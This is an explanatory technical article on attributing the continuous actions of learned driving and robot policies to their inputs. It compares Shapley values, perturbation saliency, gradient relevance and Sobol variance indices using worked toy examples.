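# Attributing the continuous actions of learned agents to their inputs

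## Policies, trajectories and what attribution has to decide

Attribution divides a quantity computed from a model's output among the model's inputs. For an image classifier, that quantity is usually the score of one class, and the result is a map of the pixels that raised or lowered it. Engineers want the same kind of account for learned agents that steer cars, move robot arms or regulate industrial plants. When a car drifts toward the kerb, for example, they need to know whether a faded lane marking or a shadow caused it. But such an agent outputs a stream of real numbers, each of which alters what the agent observes next, so engineers must first choose which of the many quantities in a drive to attribute to the inputs.

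### From one steering command to a plan

A lane-keeping controller is about the simplest agent of this kind. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained several in a driving simulator for *Testing Between the Test Cases*. Each is a small neural network that, five times a second, receives one front-camera image and returns one steering command. A separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph. The function from image to command is the agent's policy. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error), defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. A deterministic policy always returns the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy returns a probability distribution from which the agent draws its action. The primer also distinguishes discrete actions, such as moves in Go, from continuous ones, which are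 vectors of real numbers. A steering command is a vector with one entry, while a robot arm needs an entry for each joint it controls.

A trajectory is the sequence of actions a policy outputs, together with the states that follow from them where those matter. A rollout is one run of the policy in its environment or in a simulator. OpenAI uses the two words interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because a policy can output a planned trajectory that no car ever drives. For Ghalan and colleagues, a rollout is one lap on a 1.42-mile arterial road. Each lap takes a little over four minutes and contains nearly 1,300 steering decisions. A conventional controller makes a few of these decisions, at two intersections, instead of the network.

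Many current policies output a block of future actions at once, called an action chunk. In the scheme that *Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026) describes, the policy predicts H actions, the robot executes the first h without a new observation, and the policy then plans again. If each action has d numbers, the output is an H-by-d array. Its rows are consecutive actions issued at high frequency, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such actions are strongly correlated. According to *Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (2026), chunking has become the standard interface for robot policies that learn by imitation.

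Driving models plan ahead in a similar way. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts openpilot, a driver-assistance model in production use. The adapted policy outputs eight future poses of the car, covering four seconds, and makes a new plan every tenth of a second. The car therefore follows only a small part of each plan before a newer one replaces it, so explaining a plan is different from explaining the drive.

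### What a class score supplies and a trajectory lacks

Attribution poses little difficulty for a policy with discrete actions. OpenAI likens such a policy to a classifier. The network gives each action a score, and one can ask which inputs raised the score of "turn left". The score also has a natural zero. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, point out that explanations of classifiers work relative to the decision boundary, the value at which "cat" turns into "not a cat". A real-valued output has no such boundary, and it often has a physical unit.

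Letzgus and colleagues want the user to state a reference value as part of the question, and they use an auction to show how the choice of value changes the attribution. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. Relative to a price of zero, the bidders share the credit about equally, because either bid alone would have raised the price far above zero. Relative to the seller's base price of 1,000, all the credit goes to the first bidder. Similarly, a steering angle of three degrees can be compared with straight ahead, the previous command, or the average for that bend, and different inputs may account for the difference in each case.

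Early work on steering avoided much of this. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, studied PilotNet, a lane-keeping network whose only output is the inverse of the turning radius. This output has a natural reference value of zero, which means driving straight. They marked the image regions where the network's feature maps were most active, then shifted those regions sideways in 200 images. The steering output changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. This is good evidence that the marked regions affect the command. But the marking procedure uses only the activations, so it cannot distinguish regions that turn the steering left from those that turn it right, and the test measures a single command per image without its later effects.

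When a policy has several outputs per step, an attribution method must either combine them or explain each one separately. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) combines the outputs of a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor actions. The model starts from random noise and refines it into a chunk of actions over a number of steps. *GRAF-VLA* squares the action decoder's outputs and sums them over the whole chunk and every refinement step, which gives one number whose gradient can be traced back to the inputs. The resulting maps pick out regions that matter more to the robot than random regions do. However, the sum of squares ignores sign, so a push to the left counts the same as an equal push to the right. It also gives large motions more weight than small ones, even when a small motion determines whether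 the grasp succeeds.

Time brings a further complication, because early commands shape later observations. Ghalan and colleagues give a formula for the lane-keeping car. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δδ for T seconds, at speed v and with wheelbase L, the car ends up displaced sideways by

y(T) = v²T²Δδ / 2L.

The car's displacement grows with the square of the time. The car has 0.668 metres to spare on either side, and an error of 0.84 degrees uses up that margin in about 1.85 seconds. The network makes about nine decisions in that time, and the earlier decisions help shift the image on which each later one is based.

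The same feedback appears in the theory of imitation learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert would meet. Acting on its own for T steps, the policy can make up to T²ε mistakes in expectation. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the system's own dynamics are stable. These results concern imperfect imitation, but removing an input disturbs a policy in much the same way. The input's effect on the present command can differ greatly from its effect on the rest of the drive, so anyone computing an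 attribution has to decide whether to let the environment respond to the change.

### Three choices behind every attribution

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods differ only in how they remove an input, what model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise each input's influence. Their framework applies to agents almost unchanged. Attributing a policy's behaviour requires choosing which quantity to explain, what to substitute for a removed input, and how to divide effects that several inputs produce together.

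Attributing the controller's behaviour to the lane marking in its image requires three choices. The first is what to explain, such as the present steering command, the car's position two seconds later, or the chance of finishing the lap. The second is how to remove the marking, for example by painting it grey or substituting the same patch from other images of the road. The third is how to calculate the marking's contribution. It could be the change when only the marking is removed, or the marking's average effect over cases in which other parts of the image are missing too. Occlusion, one of the oldest methods in the framework, sets a patch of the image to zero and measures the change in the prediction. The permutation test replaces an input with values from other examples and measures how much worse the model does over a whole dataset. Gradient methods make an infinitesimal change instead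 of removing an input, but they also need a number to differentiate and a rule for combining the results.

The rule for joint effects matters most when inputs carry some of the same information. Suppose a policy can read the bend of the road from either the left or the right lane marking. Erasing one marking doesn't change what the policy does, but erasing both sends the car off the road. A method that removes inputs one at a time would therefore assign no influence to either marking.

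### The Shapley value

The best-known rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. It starts from a set function v. For each subset S of the inputs, v(S) is the value of the explained quantity when only the inputs in S are available. The Shapley value of input i, out of n inputs in all, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

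where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the change that it makes on joining the inputs already present. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average marginal contribution of i over all the orders in which one can add the inputs.

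This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) restate for agents in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the difference between the value with all inputs and the value with none. Linearity requires the attribution of a weighted sum of two quantities to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Symmetry gives equal shares to two inputs that make equal marginal contributions to every subset, and nullity gives nothing to an input whose marginal contribution is always zero. Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Dividing the total equally among all inputs satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it gives a share to inputs that contribute nothing.

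Two of the axioms, efficiency and linearity, bear directly on trajectories. Because of efficiency, the shares have the same unit as the quantity they explain, so we can say a lane marking contributed two of the three degrees. Linearity means the attribution of the sum of several actions is the sum of their separate attributions. It gives no such guarantee for the largest action in a plan or for a sum of squares.

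With two inputs the formula shrinks to an average of two differences:

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

Beechey and colleagues apply the Shapley value to a vehicle that reaches a junction where a road sign shows a direction, right, and a distance, 10 miles. They attribute the probability of turning right to these two inputs. Their Agent A follows the direction when it is visible and otherwise picks a side at random. The probability is then 1 with both inputs, 1 with the direction alone, 0.5 with the distance alone and 0.5 with neither. The direction receives ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the distance receives ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. Agent B can work out the turn from either input, so its probability is 1 unless both are missing, when it is 0.5. Each input therefore receives ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. The two agents behave identically at this junction whenever the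 sign is legible, and their attributions differ only because of what they would do if part of it were missing. Nobody designed a real policy to work with parts of its input missing, so the analyst has to assume how it would behave.

Exact calculation requires evaluating every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each added input. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 or 20 inputs for most problems. With more inputs than that, analysts use sampling. For example, *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026), a study of robot policies, averages over 128 random orderings.

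### One situation or many, inputs or training data

A local attribution explains the policy's behaviour in a single situation, such as one image on one bend. A global attribution covers a distribution of situations, such as all the images of a lap. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses both for a policy that runs an industrial compressed-air system. It averages attributions over many inputs to show which measurements matter in general, including pressure and the forecast. It also charts the attributions for single decisions and follows attributions through a control sequence.

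Averaging local results can hide an input's influence when the actions are signed. A lane marking may push the steering left on one bend and right on the next, so its mean contribution can be near zero even though the policy depends on it throughout. Global measures avoid this cancellation by averaging absolute contributions or by explaining an unsigned quantity, as Sobol indices do when they divide up the variance of an output.

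Attribution to inputs also differs from attribution to training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things to which a model's output can be attributed: features of the current input, examples in the training set, and internal components such as neurons. The techniques overlap heavily, and Shapley values have been used for all three, but they answer different questions. Input attribution identifies which part of the current image led to a steering action. For robots, *CUPID* (2025) estimates how much each human demonstration in the training set helped or hurt the trained policy's performance when it runs.

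### A plan small enough to work by hand

A toy policy makes it possible to compare different attributions number by number. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. From them it computes a plan of three actions:

a₁ = 2x₁

a₂ = x₁ + x₂

a₃ = x₂ + 2x₁x₂

The actions are like successive steering corrections, with the sign giving the direction. Four plans are possible, each with probability one quarter.

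| x₁ | x₂ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Researchers disagree about which quantity an attribution should divide among a learned agent's inputs. Some would divide each action separately, and others would divide the variance of the whole trajectory. Still others would explain the consequences of the actions, or the likelihood of the chosen action under the policy.

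## The view that each action should be explained on its own

One view is that each action should be explained separately, at the moment the policy outputs it. A policy is a function from observations to actions, so its current inputs fully determine only its current action. A self-driving car's position two seconds later also depends on the road surface, other traffic and later steering commands, so attributing that position to the current camera image requires assumptions about all of these. To attribute the current steering command, an engineer needs only the trained network, a recorded image and values to replace the inputs that are removed.

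Strictly, this holds only for a deterministic policy without memory. The inputs of a stochastic policy determine only the distribution, and a policy with memory has earlier observations among its inputs. Neither point weakens the argument much, since the network contains both the distribution and the memory when it acts. Separate explanations also show when an input had its influence. An engineer can see in which frame a shadow started to affect the steering, and can still add the scores over time to study the whole manoeuvre.

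### The continuous policy game

For discrete actions, Beechey and colleagues attribute the probability of the chosen action to the inputs. This fails for continuous actions. A policy might have a 10 per cent chance of steering between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees, but its chance of steering exactly 2 degrees is zero, whichever inputs are available. The set function would therefore be zero for every subset of inputs, and every input would get a Shapley value of zero.

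They therefore turn to a common type of policy that draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance. The observation x determines only the mean, μ(x), and this mean action becomes the quantity to explain. In what they call the continuous policy game, its value when only the inputs in S are known is

v(S) = E[ μ(X) | X_S = x_S ].

v(S) is the average of the agent's mean action over all the situations it visits in which the inputs in S have their present values. For example, if only the left lane marking is known, v(S) is the average steering command over all images with that left marking. The framework also permits other ways to fill in the missing inputs.

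Among all functions of the known inputs, this average has the smallest expected squared distance from the full policy's mean action, which justifies the choice. This is because the policy's mean action varies across situations that share the same known inputs, and the average of those actions is the single value closest to them in squared distance. So v(S) is the best guess at the full policy's action from partial information. It does not predict what the network would output for a half-erased image.

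The function v equals the current mean action when all inputs are known, and the policy's average action over everything it encounters when none are. The Shapley values divide the difference between these two actions among the inputs. On a road with as many left bends as right bends, the average steering angle is near zero, so the shares add up to roughly the current angle. On a circular test track, the average is a steady turn, so the shares add up only to the difference between the current command and that turn. For an arm with several joints, one can repeat the calculation for each joint.

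Beechey and colleagues ask, for instance, how much a pendulum's angular velocity contributes to the torque that a policy applies to balance it. They define the attribution and prove that it is unique, but they do not work through a continuous example, because that would require estimating both conditional averages and state visit frequencies in a continuous space. It remains unknown whether anyone can compute the attribution accurately for a policy that takes camera images. Robotics researchers had already used approximate Shapley values on small problems. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes how Remman and colleagues applied SHAP, a popular family of such approximations, to a robot arm that moves a lever. They also suggested a causal version that would include a feature's indirect effects on the output.

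The toy policy from the previous section illustrates the game. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, its plan is (2, 0, −3). The two inputs are independent and have mean zero, so the set function is easy to compute.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v({1}) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| v({2}) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| v({1,2}) | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | −1 | −2 |

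For the third action, x₁ gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(−3 − (−1)) = −1 and x₂ gets ½(−1 − 0) + ½(−3 − 0) = −2. In each column the two shares add up to the action. The second action is zero because x₁ pushes it up by 1 and x₂ pushes it down by 1. In the third action, x₁ has no effect when it is the only known input, and its share of −1 is half of the interaction effect between the two inputs. The influence of x₁ changes from +2 to −1 during the plan, which a single score for the whole plan could hide.

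### Perturbation saliency, from Atari to robot arms

Most practical work uses a cheaper score, which alters one part of the input and measures how much the policy's output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed this approach for agents that play video games. They blurred a small area around one pixel of the current frame, ran the network again, and repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction. The score of a location is

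½ |u(I) − u(I′)|²,

where I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the blur, and u is the list of raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. They chose a blur because a grey square adds edges and colours of its own, while a blurred ball simply has a less certain position. They also had a reason to prefer blurring to gradients. A gradient can point toward images that could never occur in the game, and the maps it produces are often hard to interpret.

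Their best-known case is an agent that won more than 95 per cent of its games of Pong, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. After watching it play, they first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the saliency maps showed that, as the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle changed the policy's output, while blurring the ball hardly did. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent is predictable. However, they blurred only the current frame, and the network had a memory, so it could still have used the ball's path from earlier frames. A low score for the ball in one frame therefore does not prove that the policy ignores it.

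Many game-playing agents choose an action by estimating the future reward of each one. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, note that such an estimate combines the value of the situation with the value of the action. Removing an input can therefore change every estimate without changing which action the agent chooses. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give an example from chess. In one position, the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn whose removal would improve a different move and leave the bishop move as good as before.

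To exclude both pieces, Puri and colleagues convert the values of all moves into shares that add up to one. They measure the drop Δp in the chosen move's share when a piece disappears. They also measure how much the relative values of the other moves change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With K = 1/(1 + D), the score is

2KΔp / (K + Δp),

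which is low if either Δp or K is low. Forty chess players then tried to solve 15 puzzles. They solved 72 per cent of the puzzles with these maps and 57 per cent with no map. With maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues they solved only 41 per cent, so an unfocused explanation was worse than none.

This score cannot be applied directly to steering because it needs a list of alternative actions, and a steering angle has none until someone divides its range into intervals. But a policy that outputs its action directly largely avoids the problem with the queen. If an input makes the situation better or worse without affecting what the agent does, the output does not change and the input's score is zero.

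Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also object that attributing the chosen action does not explain why the agent rejected the others. In Pac-Man, a viewer cannot tell from a bright patch over a piece of food which way the agent will go. They find the action to which each part of the screen contributes most, then take a vote among the parts within the agent's reach. For a real-valued action, the reference value supplies some of this contrast. Explaining why the car steers at three degrees rather than zero also explains why it rejected driving straight ahead.

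For continuous actions, researchers usually replace the raw scores in the formula with the action vector. In the toy policy, if a removed input is set to its average of zero, the formula gives x₁ scores of 2, 0.5 and 2 for the three actions, and x₂ scores of 0, 0.5 and 4.5. The scores have no sign, so both inputs get 0.5 for the second action even though they push it in opposite directions. The scores also don't add up to the action. Even before squaring, the changes in the third action are −2 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, which total −5 for an action of −3, because removing either input also removes their joint effect.

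Recent work applies the same approach to current robot models. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random sets of image patches and average the squared change in the predicted action over the sets that include a given patch. They call this average the patch's Interventional Significance Score. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies a version of this score to robots that follow written directions, adding up the differences in position and heading along the predicted path.

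Agrawal and colleagues check their gradient maps by measuring the distance between predicted actions. While the robot acts on clean images, they query the policy again with part of the image hidden. They measure how far the resulting action chunk lies from the one predicted from the clean images, then discard it. Across 50 simulated tasks, hiding the whole image moves the chunk by 27.57 on average. Hiding the top fifth of patches, as ranked by their method, moves it by 14.75, more than half as far. Ranking patches by attention weights is simpler and moves it by 15.12, so the gradient method has no advantage on this measure.

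### Gradients through a robot's policy

Perturbation requires running the network many times. With 100 random masks, Zhang and colleagues need 5.18 seconds to explain one decision that the policy makes in 0.079 seconds. Gradient and relevance methods work backward from the output to the inputs in one pass. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, applied three such methods to policies that turn a camera image and the state of an arm's joints into a torque for each joint.

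Kim and Choi found two reasons why methods for image classifiers do not transfer directly. First, equal torques at the shoulder and the wrist move the hand by different distances, so they weight each joint's attribution by how far the hand moves per unit of torque when that joint acts alone. Second, torques and joint positions can be negative. Relevance methods divide the output among the units of the last layer, then divide each unit's share among the units of the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. Many of the rules for dividing relevance assume positive numbers, and with mixed signs the contributions cancel. Kim and Choi therefore flip the signs of negative outputs and inputs, together with the weights attached to them.

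Both changes have drawbacks. After the flip, the result shows how much an input contributes to the size of a torque, but no longer in which direction. Weighting by hand movement brings in the mechanics of the arm, so the quantity being explained is no longer just the policy's output. Some weighting is hard to avoid when an action has several components, since even adding raw torques gives them equal weights.

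At the first step of a movement, the image has a large share of the relevance, and this share then falls while that of the joint positions rises. This makes sense because Kim and Choi trained each policy on several arrangements of arm and target, and at the start the joint positions do not reveal where the target is. When they moved the target partway through a run, the share of the joint positions dropped suddenly and recovered after several steps, while the shares of the image and the joint velocities temporarily rose. This is the most persuasive part of the study because the attribution responded to a change that the experimenters had made.

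The maps also highlighted image regions unrelated to the task, and more of them in the harder tasks, yet the robots still succeeded. Either the policies used those regions without harm, or the maps were partly wrong. The three methods gave broadly similar estimates of how much each input mattered, but they all pass information backward through the same network, so they could share an error.

Relevance is harder to calculate for more recent policies. Agrawal and colleagues study a flow-matching policy, which, like a diffusion policy, refines random noise into actions, here over 32 passes through an action decoder. Because earlier relevance methods assume a single pass, they compute the relevance at each pass and average the results. The policy predicts 50 actions at a time, and the sum of squares that they differentiate covers all 50. In one of the two test environments, however, the robot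 executes only the first 15 before planning again, so most of the explained actions are never carried out. Explaining each action on its own could leave these out.

### From squared change to KL divergence

Perturbation scores compare two actions, while a stochastic policy outputs a distribution over actions. For Gaussian policies with equal variance, the squared change in the mean action is a legitimate substitute for a comparison of the distributions. The KL divergence between two distributions p₁ and p₂ is the average of log p₁(a) − log p₂(a) over actions a drawn from p₁. Let p₁ be the policy's distribution given the full image, with mean m₁, and p₂ its distribution after the removal of a patch, with mean m₂. Both have variance s². For a single action component, the normalising constants of the two densities cancel, which leaves

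log p₁(a) − log p₂(a) = [ (a − m₂)² − (a − m₁)² ] / 2s².

Over draws from p₁, the term (a − m₁)² averages s², by the definition of variance. The term (a − m₂)² averages s² + (m₁ − m₂)², because the draws centre on m₁ and not on m₂. Subtracting one from the other gives (m₁ − m₂)² / 2s². If an action has several independent components with the same variance, their divergences add up, and

KL = |m₁ − m₂|² / 2s².

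Zhang and colleagues use this result to justify measuring squared changes in the action. Greydanus and colleagues' score has the same form with s = 1, but they applied it to raw scores for discrete actions.

Since s is the same for every patch, ranking patches by squared change gives the same order as ranking them by KL divergence. Comparing squared changes between policies is less safe because s may differ. A shift of two degrees gives a divergence of 2 if s is one degree and 8 if s is half a degree, since the same shift is larger relative to a narrower distribution. If the components of an action have different variances, each component's squared difference needs its own divisor. Otherwise a component with large numerical values, such as a force in newtons beside a position in metres, can dominate the score.

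The formula also does not measure changes in spread. Suppose that hiding a lane marking doubles the standard deviation of the steering angle but does not change its mean. The squared change in the mean is zero, while the KL divergence is log 2 + 1/8 − 1/2, or about 0.32. The formula would not detect this dependence on the marking, which can arise only if the policy outputs its own variance rather than using a fixed one.

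### Two ways round an obstacle

The case for the mean action fails when a policy has several good options. Suppose a car meets an obstacle in the middle of the road, and its policy steers 10 degrees left half the time and 10 degrees right the other half. The mean action is zero, which the policy never chooses here and which would drive the car into the obstacle. On a clear road the policy steers straight ahead, so the mean action is also zero. In the continuous policy game, v(S) is then zero whether or not the obstacle is among the known inputs. The obstacle gets a Shapley value of zero, although it causes every swerve. The squared change in the mean is also zero.

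Multimodal distributions, which have several separate peaks, are common in robotics. According to Agrawal and colleagues, they are a main reason designers adopted diffusion and flow-matching decoders. Such a decoder can reproduce both ways round the obstacle, but the resulting distribution has no simple density like that of a Gaussian, and the derivation above does not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues test their score on a flow-matching policy, but they acknowledge that it can fail when actions are multimodal, because errors based on a mean or a single prediction hide effects specific to one option.

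They defend the score by arguing that the policy follows a single dominant course of action in their tasks, and they support this with plots of the robot hand's paths in four tasks. These plots combine episodes in which the objects start in different places. It would be better to sample many actions from the policy for the same observation and check whether they form one cluster or several.

Another response is to fix the random noise. Agrawal and colleagues start the decoder from the same noise vector in every comparison, so a difference between two actions comes from the hidden patches and not from chance. With the noise fixed, each observation again produces a single action. But the explanation applies only to that draw of the noise. With a different draw, the car would pass on the other side, and the inputs' contributions to the steering angle could have opposite signs.

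Fixed noise also allows minor details to get high scores. Suppose the car is about to steer 10 degrees left, and blurring the obstacle makes it drive straight on. The action changes by 10 degrees, with a square of 100. If the choice between left and right is finely balanced, blurring an irrelevant patch of sky might make the car steer 10 degrees right instead. The action then changes by 20 degrees, with a square of 400, so the sky would seem four times as important as the obstacle.

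A better remedy is to attribute the probability of an event instead of an average action. The probability that the car steers more than 5 degrees to either side is one with the obstacle and zero on a clear road, so the obstacle now gets credit for the swerve. Attributing the probability of passing on the left would show which inputs determine the side. Both are probabilities, so the game for discrete actions applies to them. The analyst must know in advance which options are worth distinguishing, which is easy for one obstacle and much harder for a robot hand with many possible grasps. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to find scores that separate the options.

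### A policy that never varies

The opposite extreme is a policy that always takes the same action. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) computed Shapley values for agents in the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner, using 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen. One agent, trained with the A2C algorithm, took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states of MsPacman and action 4 in all 278,159 recorded states of RoadRunner, and its attributions were negligible in both games. These actions are discrete, but the same holds for a continuous policy whose mean action is constant, because v(S) is then equal for every subset and no input makes any marginal contribution.

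For the Atari agent this is a reasonable answer, because nothing on the screen affected what it did. It is less satisfactory for a car on a long straight road. If the car is well centred in every recorded image and the policy always steers at zero degrees, the lane markings receive no attribution. Yet the policy might correct the steering as soon as the car drifted. In that case, adding images of a drifting car to the sample would give the markings some attribution, even though the policy is unchanged. A near-zero attribution can therefore result from a narrow choice of situations as well as from a policy that ignores its inputs.

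## The view that the variance of the whole trajectory should be explained

Sensitivity analysis studies how a model's output responds to its inputs. The analyst first chooses which situations to ask about by giving each input a probability distribution. An input then matters to the extent that its variation makes the output vary. On the long straight road, the lane markings should therefore receive no attribution, because the analyst asked only about well-centred cars.

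The method comes from engineering and the natural sciences, where the model is usually a simulator and the inputs are uncertain constants, such as the infection rate of a disease. Researchers use it to decide which constants to measure more carefully and which they can safely fix at a typical value. Many of these simulators produce curves over time, so researchers have also worked out how to treat a trajectory as a single output.

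In such a simulator, an input usually keeps one value throughout a run. For a policy, the natural counterparts are the observation from which it computes a whole action chunk and a condition that holds for a whole drive, such as fog or tyre grip. Later camera images are not independent inputs to a drive, because earlier steering commands help determine them.

### Splitting the output into effects

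The method first splits the output itself into effects, using what statisticians call the Hoeffding or Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, set it out for image classifiers. Let Y be the output and X₁ to X_d the inputs, which must be independent of one another. The first terms are

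f₀ = E[Y]

fᵢ = E[Y | Xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ = E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀

and so on, up to a term that involves all d inputs. The constant f₀ is the average output. The term fᵢ is the amount by which the best guess at the output changes once Xᵢ is known. The term fᵢⱼ is the further change from knowing both inputs, beyond what each contributes alone, so it is their interaction. There are 2^d terms in all, and they add up to Y.

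Every term except f₀ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Any two terms differ in at least one input, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances:

Var(Y) = Σ Var(fᵢ) + Σ Var(fᵢⱼ) + …

This step needs independence, and dependent inputs call for a different treatment.

In the toy policy, the third action is a₃ = x₂ + 2x₁x₂, and its average is zero. Knowing only x₁ does not help predict the action, because x₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so f₁ = 0. If only x₂ is known, the best guess is x₂, because the product averages to zero. The remaining term, 2x₁x₂, is the interaction. The three parts have variances of 0, 1 and 4, which add up to the action's variance of 5.

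### First-order, closed and total indices

Dividing each variance by the total gives the Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The first-order Sobol index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one learned the value of Xᵢ. The closed index applies the same formula to a group of inputs. It includes their individual effects and their interactions with one another, but not their interactions with inputs outside the group.

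The total index counts everything in which an input takes part. With X₋ᵢ for all inputs except Xᵢ, it is

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y),

the share of the variance that remains, on average, when one knows every other input. For the third action, x₁ has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 4/5, while x₂ has 1/5 and 1. The closed index of the pair is 1. The first-order indices add up to only 1/5 because they leave out the interaction, and the total indices add up to 9/5 because they count it twice. Shapley effects avoid both problems by sharing interactions among the inputs involved.

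An input can therefore have a first-order index of zero and still affect the output strongly. A total index of zero, however, means that the input has no effect anywhere in the stated range, except in cases with zero probability.

These numbers depend on the input distribution. If x₁ equals +1 nine times out of ten instead of half the time, the variance of a₃ rises to 8.2. x₂ alone accounts for 6.76 of this and the interaction for 1.44. The first-order index of x₂ rises from 20 to 82 per cent, although the policy has not changed. A Sobol index is therefore incomplete without a stated input distribution.

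### Estimating the indices by swapping columns

For a neural network, nobody can calculate the conditional averages exactly. The standard estimate starts from two tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input. For each input i, the analyst makes a third table C by copying A and replacing column i with the same column from B. After running the model on every row of all the tables, Fel and colleagues use the estimators

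Sᵢ ≈ 1 − Σ [f(Bⱼ) − f(Cⱼ)]² / 2NV

Tᵢ ≈ Σ [f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ)]² / 2NV,

where j runs over the N rows and V is the variance of the output in the sample.

These estimators work because half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance. Matching rows of A and C differ only in input i, so the differences between their outputs measure how much the output varies when the other inputs stay fixed. Matching rows of B and C share only input i, so their output differences measure the variance that remains once that input is known. In the toy policy, redrawing x₁ flips it half the time, and each flip changes the third action by 4. The average squared change is 8, and half of that is 4, or four fifths of the variance.

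Tables A and B require N runs each, and each input requires another N for its own table C. The total is therefore N(d + 2) runs, which grows linearly with the number of inputs instead of doubling with each one. Fel and colleagues divide an image into an 11-by-11 grid and fade each of the 121 patches by a random amount toward a baseline brightness, such as black. With N = 32, this takes 3,936 runs, about half as many as RISE, an earlier method that also uses random masks. In a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels first, the classifier's score averaged 0.121, where lower is better. With only 492 runs it averaged 0.151, still well below the 0.235 for deleting pixels at random.

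The number of runs is manageable for a single decision. The robot policy that Zhang and colleagues explained takes 0.079 seconds per decision, and at that speed 3,936 runs in sequence take about five minutes. Complete drives take longer. Six driving conditions with N = 1,000 would require 8,000 laps of the lane-keeping course, or more than 22 days of simulated driving. But each run produces the whole trajectory, so the same laps provide the indices for every time step.

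Polynomial chaos requires less computation. It fits a polynomial to a moderate number of runs and calculates the indices from its coefficients. The polynomial's terms are uncorrelated under the chosen input distribution, so each squared coefficient is a separate part of the variance. The toy policy already has this form. Its third action has coefficients 1 for x₂ and 2 for x₁x₂, so these terms contribute 1 and 4 to the variance.

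A polynomial chaos expansion with d inputs and polynomials up to degree p has (d + p)! / (d! p!) terms. Eight inputs and degree three give 165 terms. In *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes*, Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith (2017) found that about 600 runs were enough for a cholera model of this size. With 121 image patches, even degree two gives 7,503 terms, more than the number of runs in the swapping method. Techniques that keep only a few terms can help, but polynomial chaos suits a few driving conditions much better than raw pixels.

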